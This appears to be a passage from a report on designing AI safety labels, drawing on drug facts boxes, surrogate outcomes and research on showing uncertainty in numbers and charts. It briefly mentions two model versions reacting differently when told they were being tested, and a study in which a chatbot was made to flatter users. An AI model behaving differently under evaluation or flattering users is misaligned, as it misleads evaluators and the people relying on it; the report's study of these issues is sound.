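The table shows the main results from four tests of the box. In the last two, a comparison group saw ordinary drug advertisements without the box.

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit table only (2004) | 203 | 97% read percentages correctly |
| Full box for a breast cancer drug (2007) | 274 | Four in five questions right on average |
| Two heartburn drugs (2009) | 231 | 68% chose the better drug, against 31% without the box |
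| Two heart drugs (2009) | 219 | 72% knew how much one drug cut heart attacks, against 9% without the box |

Wiencke adds in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70 percent of people with the box recognized the better heartburn drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8 percent of those without it. In the heart study, 65 percent of people without the box overestimated the drug's benefit at least tenfold.

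These effects are very large, but the ordinary advertisements gave no figures for how well the drugs worked. The trials therefore show that giving figures helps, though another clear format might work as well as the box. The choices were also hypothetical, and Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest as co-founders of the company Informulary.

Studies by US regulators support the basic finding. The FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, a report to Congress, describes a test in which 5,068 people with heartburn could look back at an advertisement while answering questions about it. When the advertisement gave percentages and frequencies, 75 to 89 percent of people answered questions about them correctly, compared with 0 to 23 percent when it gave no numbers. In another study, people with high cholesterol had to answer from memory, and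 only 42 percent of those who saw a print advertisement with both formats remembered how many patients the drug helped. A label that people need to check while choosing should therefore stay in view.

The cholesterol study also found a halo effect. People generally thought the more effective drug was less risky, although both versions of the advertisement described the same risks. A high score for refusing weapons requests could similarly make readers of an AI label less worried about privacy.

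### Why US regulators did not adopt it

FDA staff tried making boxes themselves in 2007 and 2008. They liked the idea but found the boxes difficult to make for drugs with several uses or complicated trials, and managers chose not to continue. In 2009, the agency's advisers on risk communication recommended the box as a model for patient leaflets. In 2010, Congress asked the FDA to determine whether standardized summaries in drug advertising would improve decisions.

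The FDA eventually declined to require these boxes. It accepted that numbers could help people remember and understand a drug's effects, but concluded that no single format would work for every drug. A small box might not have room for conflicting trials, and showing only the largest or newest could mislead readers.

These difficulties are real, but they come mostly from making one rule for all drugs. The FDA acknowledged that a standard summary might work for a drug with one use and straightforward results, and it could have started with those drugs. At a 2011 meeting, one of its advisers, Dr Brewer, suggested another approach, in which a label could give a number when the evidence supports one and a sentence or two when studies conflict. Brewer then asked where to draw the line between the two, and the same question arises in deciding when to withhold an AI safety score.

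Other organizations can publish boxes without waiting for a regulator. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from the Lisa Schwartz Foundation for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful benefit for memory, reasoning or functioning. The official US and European patient leaflets generally leave out how well a drug works.

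### Surrogate outcomes and short records

Accurate numbers can still measure the wrong thing. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as cholesterol level or tumour size, that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. In 2008, the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it modestly slowed tumour growth. A later trial did not show that women taking it lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011.

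Many people assume that approved drugs have stronger evidence behind them than they do. Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults for a study published in 2011. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39 percent wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 percent wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

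The study also tested short explanations. Participants chose between two free cholesterol drugs with the same side effects. One reduced heart attacks, and the other was known only to lower cholesterol. A non-directive explanation added that nobody knew whether the second drug would help patients feel better or live longer. A directive version also advised people to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

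Participants then chose between two equally effective heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one eight years older. The explanation was that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after many people have used a new drug. The directive version added advice to ask for a drug with a longer record.

| Choice | No explanation | Explanation only | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
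| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The advice made no visible difference. If the three groups were about the same size, the study could have missed an effect of up to four or five percentage points, but a larger one is unlikely. A publisher can therefore explain a weakness and let readers decide, with little loss of effect. The explanations also had limited influence, as 47 percent of people still preferred the new heartburn drug after reading that its rare side effects might be unknown.

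Each choice in this study had a better answer, unlike in the surveys of trust in COVID-19 figures. The study therefore offers some evidence that disclosing a weakness can improve decisions as well as lower confidence.

### Disclosing weak evidence for cancer drugs

Researchers at the London School of Economics have extended this work to cancer drugs. Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* reports a May 2025 survey of 1,105 American adults. Its design and dates match the trial registered as NCT06997185. Participants imagined being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. They saw a table of a new drug's benefits and risks and rated how likely they would be to take it. They then read one of five statements about a weakness in the evidence and answered again.

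| Weakness in the statement | Fall in share likely to take the drug | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers had shown only that the drug shrinks tumours | 14.6 points | 7.9 to 21.2 |
| Nobody knew whether patients would notice an improvement | 12.0 points | 5.9 to 18.1 |
| Researchers had followed patients for only a short time | 5.1 points | −0.2 to 10.5 |
| All five statements combined | 10.0 points | 7.3 to 12.7 |

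The other two statements were that nobody had compared the drug with other treatments and that nobody had studied it in patients of the woman's race and ethnicity. The 5.1-point figure for short follow-up needs some caution, because the before and after percentages printed for that group differ by 9.6 points.

Overall, the share of people likely to take the drug fell from 67.4 to 57.3 percent. The odds ratio was 2.98, which in this design appears to mean that about three people turned against the drug for each one who turned towards it, or roughly 170 people compared with 55. Some of these changes were probably noise, since a warning about evidence gives people little reason to want a drug more. The study had no control group that answered twice without reading a warning, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

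More than half the participants would still have taken the drug. That may be reasonable for someone with few options, and it suggests that a frank warning doesn't deter everyone. The share who felt certain the drug would work fell only slightly, from 37.1 to 34.5 percent. Perhaps people understood that the drug might shrink a tumour and still not be worth taking. Ninety-one percent thought such uncertainties should always be communicated.

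Larger trials should answer some of the open questions. Tundra Space's *Communicating Multiple Uncertainties Associated With the Benefits and Risks*, a copy of a registry entry, lists a trial that enrolled 3,184 people in July 2025 to test statements about several weaknesses at once. Tundra Space's *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs and Patients' Treatment Preferences* describes another, which has the missing control group and a plan to question 3,000 current or former cancer patients by October 2026. Tundra Space's *Patients' Expectations About the Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs* describes a third, which would test whether adding survival data to a surrogate result makes patients' expectations more accurate, the outcome that studies of over-trust most need to measure.

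### The black triangle

European regulators use an upside-down black triangle in the leaflet to mark medicines they are watching especially closely, including new ones with a short record. The sentence beside it reads, "This medicinal product is subject to additional monitoring." Regulators also use the triangle to encourage people to report side effects. The UK used it first, and the European Union later adopted it.

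Schwartz and Woloshin want a similar flag in the United States, but they cite no evidence that patients understand the triangle. Its wording is ambiguous, since one patient may take "additional monitoring" to mean that doctors know little about the drug, and another may feel safer because someone is monitoring it.

*Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs* (Craven, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,597 people who had had cancer. They read a notice stating that a drug had conditional, not full, approval and might lose it at short notice. Even so, 56 percent wrongly believed that researchers had tested the drug's effectiveness extensively, and only 12 percent believed they had not. The survey can't show whether the notice helped, because it had no comparison group that didn't see the notice.

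The notice described the drug's legal status, while the more successful explanations described what nobody knew about its effects. A "preview" label on an AI model may have the same problem. It shows that the model is new, but users have to guess what that means for its safety.

### A refusal rate is a surrogate

Parents and governments care about whether anyone gets hurt, but a test that counts refusals measures only what a chatbot does. A refusal prevents harm only if the person asking could have caused harm with the answer and doesn't get similar help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to help with a scam and it refuses 950 of them. If 800 of those find equally good help elsewhere, the chatbot kept useful help from at most 15 percent of the would-be scammers, despite refusing 95 percent.

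The surrogate can even favour the worse chatbot. A crude test could reward a chatbot for abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager, although it might do worse than one that responds kindly and suggests where to get help.

Refusal rates are still useful, just as cholesterol levels are. Medical researchers judge a surrogate by checking, across many trials, whether the drugs that improve it most also help patients most. AI researchers could check whether models with higher refusal rates cause fewer serious incidents per million conversations. OpenAI took a step towards this by comparing simulated and real use, but it predicted how often models misbehaved, not how often people came to harm. Until someone does this, a label could read, "This chatbot refused 95 of 100 harmful requests. Nobody has measured how much harm this prevents."

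### A new model has a short record

The typical trial behind a new drug lasts about 14 weeks and includes about 450 patients, according to Schwartz and Woloshin. Even if all 450 took the drug and none had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 1 in 150 people, by the statistical rule of three. Tysabri's makers withdrew it soon after its launch because of two cases of an unexpected and often fatal brain infection.

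AI tests miss rare failures for the same reason. If a model fails dangerously on 1 in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such failure. Ten million similar requests from users would produce about 100 dangerous failures. The heartburn explanation could work here with little change: "This model came out in November 2026. Rare but serious failures may appear only after many people have used it."

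The directive version would be poor advice for AI. The two heartburn drugs were equally effective, so the longer record was a good reason to prefer the older one. But an older AI model may have a longer record and much weaker safeguards than a newer one. A label should make clear that a new model is less well understood, without implying that it is more dangerous.

### Where the comparison breaks down

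Drug trials usually compare people who take a drug with people who take a placebo or another treatment. AI has no standard trial, and most AI safety tests involve no users, so it isn't obvious what belongs in the second column of an AI facts box. Results for a previous version or a competitor, tested on the same prompts, would help buyers compare products. A comparison with what people could find using an ordinary search engine might be closer to a placebo comparison, because it would show how much danger the model adds.

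Developers also update models often, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same. A popular chatbot can build up a larger record of use in a week than many drugs do in years, but part of that record may not apply to the next version. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, reacted very differently when a researcher told them they were in a test. A label therefore needs to state which version testers used and how long it has been available.

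The FDA's main objection to the box applies even more strongly to AI. A drug with four approved uses could have four boxes, but people use one chatbot for homework, medical questions, programming and companionship, and may find new uses. A publisher could make boxes for a few common uses, such as homework help for teenagers, and state that the results don't cover other uses.

AI developers often run their own tests. Drug companies also submit their own trial results, and they write the first version of their labels. But FDA reviewers spend up to a year examining a company's evidence, and medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, which makes unfavourable results harder to hide. AI developers can often choose a test, run it and publish the score without either check.

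Outside review doesn't guarantee that readers learn about the problems it finds. Wang and colleagues cite a study of new cancer drugs in which the FDA's labels for doctors reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that its own reviewers considered important. An AI company could also leave outside reviewers' doubts off its label, unless the reviewers have the right to publish them.

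## Showing uncertainty in numbers and charts

Experiments suggest that showing a range beside a number reduces readers' trust very little. Publishers of safety scores may still worry about losing trust, as data journalists who took part in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) did with their own readers. A more serious problem is that many people misread ranges, especially in charts.

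### What a range costs in trust

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, reported five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Everyone saw a central estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust by clearly more than chance.

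*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison with COVID-19 statistics. In spring 2020, people in 12 countries (10,519 in total) read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one group also saw a range from 10 to 34 percent. Another 2,309 people in the UK read about current or forecast deaths. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with no mention of uncertainty. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

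| Study | Number, with range | Number, with sentence | Source, with range | Source, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four experiments, pooled | −0.15* | −0.55* | −0.03 | −0.21* |
| COVID-19, 12 countries | −0.11* | −0.19* | −0.04 | −0.09* |
| COVID-19, UK | +0.07 | −0.25* | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The fifth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues ran on the *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. All three versions of the article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version thought the figure was slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19), but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist didn't clearly change. The people who chose to answer already trusted the statisticians, so less trusting readers might react differently.

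The word "estimated" had no effect on how uncertain people thought a number was. In one experiment, trust fell when the text gave "±99,000" or a range with no central figure, but it did not reliably fall when a range followed the central figure. In a later experiment about migration, the ± sign did not clearly reduce trust, and people's views on immigration did not affect how they reacted to the uncertainty.

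Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. An earlier review by van der Bles and colleagues describes older studies in which 25 to 49 percent of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Ranges didn't raise average trust in any of the newer experiments, so a publisher shouldn't expect to gain trust by printing one.

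A small loss of trust is good for publishers, but it may also mean that readers pay too little attention to the range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and people thought the number was about equally uncertain each time. Without context, they may not have known whether a range of 142,000 people was wide. Readers of AI grades could have the same difficulty. For a failure rate of 3 percent, the interval from a test of 100 prompts is more than ten times as wide as the interval from one of 10,000. People might notice such a large difference, but a publisher could make sure by adding "this is a wide range because the test was small".

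### How readers misread bars and intervals

A chart lets people see how wide an interval is, but the most familiar design, a bar with a thin line (an error bar) showing the interval, causes errors of its own.

Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, showed people a bar whose top marked an average and asked how likely a particular value was to belong to the data. People thought values inside the bar were more likely than values outside it that were equally far from the average.

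In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) found the same bias in bar charts with error bars. They asked 96 people to judge 36 charts each, showing election polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns with a margin of error. A red dot marked a possible outcome, and people rated how likely it was. With bar charts, people rated dots below the average as more likely than dots above it. The bias was not significant with three symmetrical designs: a box plot, a violin plot (a shape that is widest at the most plausible values) and a gradient plot (a band of colour that fades towards less plausible values).

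People did worse when the margin of error was moved from the chart into a caption. In a second experiment, 48 people read a possible outcome in text below a bar and predicted which side of it the real result would fall on. When the chart still had an error bar, 92 percent of their answers matched the side the poll suggested. When the margin of error was only in the text, this fell to 62 percent, yet people felt more confident. Explaining how to read the chart may work better. *Estimating Bar Graph Averages* found that this reduced the bias, while adding confidence intervals did not.

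Some people don't realize that the top of a bar is an average. In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, Wilmer and Kerns (2025) showed 134 people bar charts from psychology textbooks and asked them to draw 20 values that could have produced each average. In 27 percent of the drawings, most or all of the values were inside the bar, as if its top were the maximum. In 35 percent, the values were spread about evenly instead of thinning out towards the extremes. About half the drawings had at least one of these errors.

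If a chatbot fails on 3 of 100 prompts, a bar showing its failure rate could make it look safer than it is, because readers are biased towards values inside the bar. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 5 percent would fail on exactly 3 of 100 prompts about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a true rate of 1 percent. Yet readers may think 1 percent is likelier because it lies inside the bar, while 5 percent lies outside. A bar showing the 97 percent of safe answers would instead push readers towards overestimating the failure rate.

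People also misread an interval around an average as the spread of individual outcomes. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked 2,351 people to imagine a boulder-sliding contest on ice. Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one. Single slides varied by about 30 metres either way, so the special boulder would win only 57 percent of the time.

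One group saw 95% intervals for the average distances. These didn't overlap and extended only about a metre either way, because they came from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Another group saw prediction intervals, which show where 95% of single slides would land, and these overlapped almost completely. People who saw the narrow intervals put the chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw the wide ones. They also offered 80 "Ice Dollars" for the special boulder, while the other group offered 50, although its expected benefit was worth only 17.50. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

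Trained professionals make this mistake too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty in the average. Showing both kinds of uncertainty made their judgements more accurate.

A safety chart could mislead buyers in the same way. Suppose one chatbot fails on 2 percent of 10,000 harmful requests and another fails on 3 percent. Their intervals don't overlap, so the first is very probably safer on such requests, and a buyer might expect it to do better nearly every time. But if their failures are independent, the two would do equally well on about 95 of every 100 requests, mostly because both would answer safely. The difference could matter to a company that receives a million harmful requests, but a family might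 never notice it.

### Icon arrays, dotplots, animation and palettes

Several newer designs show uncertainty as things people can count. The simplest is an icon array, a grid of usually 100 identical symbols, with some coloured to show how many people or cases are affected. In two small experiments in 2009, Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer found that adding icon arrays helped people understand medical risks more accurately, whether or not they were good with numbers. But people also thought the risks were less serious than when they saw numbers alone, which could be a drawback for a safety warning.

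A quantile dotplot shows how plausible different values are. To make one with 20 dots, a designer divides the range of possible values into 20 slices that are equally likely to contain the true value, then draws a dot for each slice at its place on the scale, stacking dots that are close together. For a chatbot that failed on 3 of 100 prompts, 3 dots would be below 2 percent, 12 between 2 and 5 percent, and 5 above 5 percent, assuming that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test. A reader can count the 5 dots above 5 percent and see about a 1 in 4 chance that the true rate is in that range, which an interval doesn't show.

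Dotplots can improve decisions as well as understanding. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues, people decided when to catch a bus and earned more for better choices. With 50-dot plots, their choices were worth 97 percent of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time.

A hypothetical outcome plot shows uncertainty through animation. Each frame shows one plausible value drawn at random, and likelier values appear more often. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that people judged two or three quantities much more accurately with these animations than with the static charts. For a single quantity, accuracy was mostly similar. In the second boulder experiment, Hofman and colleagues found that animations of single slides worked about as well as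 prediction intervals.

Animation therefore seems best suited to comparing products. Suppose one chatbot failed on 20 of 1,000 prompts and another on 30 of a different 1,000. Each frame would show a plausible true failure rate for each chatbot, and the first would have the lower rate in about 92 of every 100 frames. This would work on a website but not on a printed label or in a newspaper, and readers have to watch long enough to see the frames in which the first chatbot does not have the lower rate.

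Designers also have to decide whether to mark the central estimate. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested intervals, smooth curves, dotplots and animations, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. But in one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, leaving the central estimate out of text reduced trust, so it's probably better to include the estimate without making it much more prominent than the range.

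A value-suppressing palette is a set of colours for maps and tables that distinguishes fewer values as uncertainty grows. Suppose a table shows failure rates for eight chatbots on 12 hazards. Cells with very little uncertainty could use eight colours, ranging from very low to very high failure rates. Cells with more uncertainty would use four paler colours, then two, and the most uncertain cells would all be the same grey. Readers then couldn't rank two chatbots on tests too small to separate them. Michael Correll, Dominik Moritz and Jeffrey Heer introduced these palettes in 2018. They found that people gave uncertainty more weight in decisions when using them than when using ordinary maps that show value and uncertainty independently. On a safety table, however, readers could take a grey cell to mean "not tested", so it would need a label such as "too uncertain to rank".

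### A range together with stated confidence

All these designs can leave out the forecaster's or tester's doubts about the method itself. In 2021, Lace Padilla and colleagues tested a simple remedy by showing a forecast's range with a phrase that gave the forecaster's confidence as low, medium or high. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports that members of the public generally used the phrase to adjust their decisions, and that showing it with the range could make them more cautious.

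Fygenson and colleagues extended this work in three experiments with 923 people, who played the operator of an electricity grid in an area at risk of wildfire. Participants saw a chart of past and forecast wind speeds with a 50% interval, and decided whether to switch off a circuit in case the wind rose above 50 miles per hour. They earned small bonuses for correct decisions, paid a fee for each shutdown, and lost more if they left the circuit on in high wind. Under these rules, the best choice was to leave the circuit on when the chance of high wind was 25% or less and switch it off when the chance was 50% or more.

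In the first experiment, "low" confidence made people more likely to switch off the circuit when the chance was 25 percent, but less likely at 50 or 75 percent. They seem to have become less sure what to do, rather than more cautious. "High" confidence had little effect compared with no statement of confidence, which fits Schneider and colleagues' finding that people tend to assume the evidence is good. The researchers did not try to establish how much "low" confidence should change a decision, so the results can't show whether people overreacted.

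If readers of AI grades behave similarly, a "low confidence" rating may discourage buyers when the score is good, as intended, but lead them to give the product the benefit of the doubt when the score is poor. A grader with weak evidence of a serious danger should therefore tell buyers what to do until someone has tested the product further, such as not giving it to children.

The later experiments added icons to the words or changed how the interval itself looked, and several of these designs affected decisions about as much as words alone did. People rated red, yellow and green icons as suggesting danger much more strongly than the other designs did, while blurred or transparent icons suggested uncertainty without danger. A red mark for weak evidence could therefore make readers think the product itself is dangerous.

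### One failure rate shown in three ways

A test result can be reported in words: "The chatbot gave unsafe answers to 3 of 100 harmful requests. The true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to more than 8 in 100." This gives the size of the test and both ends of the range, and people can repeat it aloud. But it doesn't show that rates near 3 in 100 are more plausible than rates near 8 in 100, and a journalist could easily quote only the first sentence.

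The next version is a bar, with the 95% interval drawn below it.

```
0%        2%        4%        6%        8%        10%
███████████████
   ├───────────┼──────────────────────────┤
```

Readers can see at once that the interval is wide and extends further above the estimate than below it. The chart doesn't show how many prompts the testers used, or that values near the ends of the interval are less plausible than those near the middle. The choice of scale also affects the impression, since both the bar and its interval would look tiny on an axis from 0 to 100 percent.

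An icon array of the same result has three dark squares.

```
■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

This is probably the easiest version to understand, because it shows the failures and the safe answers together. But it leaves out the uncertainty about the failure rate. A chatbot that failed on 300 of 10,000 prompts would get the same picture, although the evidence would be much stronger. A designer could add two smaller grids with 1 and 8 dark squares, labelled "could be as low as" and "could be as high as", or shade five more squares to show the upper end.

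The sentence seems the safest choice for a label, with an icon array for readers who find pictures easier. A bar is most useful for comparing several products, but a dot with an interval would also allow this without biasing readers towards values inside the bar. These are guesses from research on other subjects, so a publisher should test them by asking readers how high the true rate could be.

### A precise picture of a poor test

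All these versions show only direct uncertainty. A larger test makes each of them look more precise, even if the test is badly designed. If a judge model raises no false alarms but misses half of all unsafe answers, a chatbot that fails on 6 percent of prompts will appear to fail on about 3 percent. With 100 prompts, the interval is 0.6 to 8.5 percent, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 2.7 to 3.4 percent, which looks more convincing but excludes the true rate. The dots in a dotplot would cluster around 3 percent, and the frames of an animation would barely differ.

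A carefully drawn chart can make readers too trusting, because they may reasonably assume that it shows all the uncertainty. A written warning can help, but Holst's trials suggest that some people become too distrustful when they see both a margin of error and a description of the evidence.

Testers can sometimes include part of the indirect uncertainty in the range. If they know only that the judge catches between half and all of the unsafe answers, they can extend the upper end of the interval from 3.4 percent to nearly 7. The chart then looks as uncertain as the evidence is, and readers have one range to interpret instead of a range and a warning. This works only when testers can put limits on the error. If all the prompts were in English, they have no sound way to extend the range to cover Spanish, so they have to add "tested only in English" to the label.

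## Designing a label that carries the grade and its evidence

A safety label has room for perhaps a hundred words, and someone in a hurry may read only one. Its designers must decide which facts about the evidence to print, how much those facts should affect the grade, and what people will still learn about the evidence when a salesperson quotes only the grade.

### Evaluation Cards: evidence without a grade

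*Evaluation Cards* describes a public website that shows the evidence behind AI test results and lets readers judge for themselves. The site collects results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, works out which names refer to the same model or benchmark, and adds four signals.

| Signal | Question | What the card shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run the test again? | Missing settings, such as the one that controls how much a model's answers vary |
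| Reporting completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | The share of 28 fields that contain information |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether it came from the developer or an outsider, and known risks of the benchmark |
| Comparability | Do scores from different sources agree? | A flag when they differ by more than 5 percent, with any known differences in set-up |

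Readers can switch between two views of the same records. The research mode lists each missing setting by name. The default summary mode describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also includes three short notes on each benchmark, covering what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

The project gives no grades because its completeness score measures only how complete the documentation is. A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a weak test and advertise the result as proof of safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". That is a good reason not to grade documentation, but the cards also don't judge whether a test score is good enough for a particular use, so a purchasing manager has to decide that alone.

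In June 2026 the site held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each entry in an audit of these results was one model's result on one measure of one benchmark, and 96.5 percent of entries lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from a single party, so they could not be compared with anyone else's.

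When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for Llama 3.2 on a knowledge test, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Some of these conflicts may be matching errors, because the site's software identified benchmarks correctly in only 77.4 percent of a sample. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, two 100-question tests of a model that gets half its answers right would trigger the flag more than 40 percent of the time. Failure rates of 0.5 and 4 percent on two very large safety tests would not trigger it, although one rate is eight times the other.

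Safety benchmarks did better on independence. Only 0.8 percent of their results came from developers alone, compared with 15.1 percent for tests of AI agents. The site misses results that nobody has submitted or collected, so the 0.8 percent figure may not reflect the private tests in developers' system cards.

A warning about missing settings would apply to 96.5 percent of the entries in the audit. Like a saturated test, it can't help anyone choose between products. A label should give priority to weaknesses that differ from one product to the next.

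Nobody has shown that lay readers understand the cards. The researchers interviewed 12 people (ten in some passages, including the abstract), mostly professional evaluators, engineers and policy staff recruited through their own networks. None took part as a parent or an ordinary customer. One policy specialist was delighted by how much time the site saved, but the interviewers asked what people needed and liked, and did not check whether they interpreted the caveats correctly.

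### What readers do with warnings and cards

A warning can change what people think of a chatbot without clearly changing the chatbot's effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot for eight turns about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

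The table shows each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear effect | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15* | −0.11* |
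| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

People who saw the explicit warnings trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were about as willing as other participants to leave the conflict unrepaired. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the strongest banner, people's belief that they were right fell by 0.09, nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11), though only the fall in trust was clearly more than chance. The 95% interval for the change in belief ran from −0.20 to +0.02. That range includes a fall of 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so a small benefit is still possible.

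A safety grade also differs from the banner because people would ideally read it before choosing a chatbot, whereas they see the banner while already talking to one. The outcome closest to that choice is the likelihood of using the chatbot again, which did fall. Still, the experiment is a reason not to judge a label by trust ratings alone.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared during conversations when software detected a possible problem. Participants reported checking important or doubtful claims more often, but in most logged interactions they continued without responding. They rated warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful 80 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for warnings about treating the AI as human. People may find a warning more useful when it concerns a decision they are about to make.

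Explaining a model's limits in advance has also had modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 adults in the UK to assess an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the system's predictions, a second saw two confident ones, a third saw two uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated how far they trusted the prediction in each of 15 cases and how accurate they thought it was, and those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

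The clearest difference was between people who had seen the effect of altered photographs and people who had seen no examples. It appeared in ratings of individual cases, but not in a general trust questionnaire after the researchers allowed for people's earlier attitudes. Confident and uncertain examples had similar effects, and people's trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely trust matched performance, and the introduction added about 3 percent. But part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because even if everyone gave the same trust rating, it would be further from actual performance for some sets of cases than for others. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were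 much closer, at 6.4 and 5.4 percent. It may still help to link a safety label to a few real answers, including failures, as long as the tester selects them at random.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) is the most encouraging study for label designers. The researchers designed a one-page card describing an AI system's purpose, data, benefits and risks, and compared it with a full report containing similar information. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant used the card for one imaginary supermarket system and the report for another, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

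| Members of the public | Report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Average email rating | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred this format | 30% | 70% |

Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails in less time with the card. But emails were rated higher if they mentioned risks, benefits and safeguards, which the card listed in separate sections, so people could score well by copying its headings. The card gave each model's accuracy without the number of tests, and nobody asked participants how reliable that figure was. The study therefore supports using a short format to list facts, but it doesn't show that people can weigh evidence with one. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts understood short AI model cards better than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading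 the short ones.

Evidence on seals and certificates is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews studies in which labels had no effect on trust and others in which seals on shopping websites raised it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people valued AI labels modelled on energy and nutrition labels but had trouble with technical terms. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and recruited through social media, so their participants were probably more interested in labels than most shoppers are.

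### Three designs for the same two results

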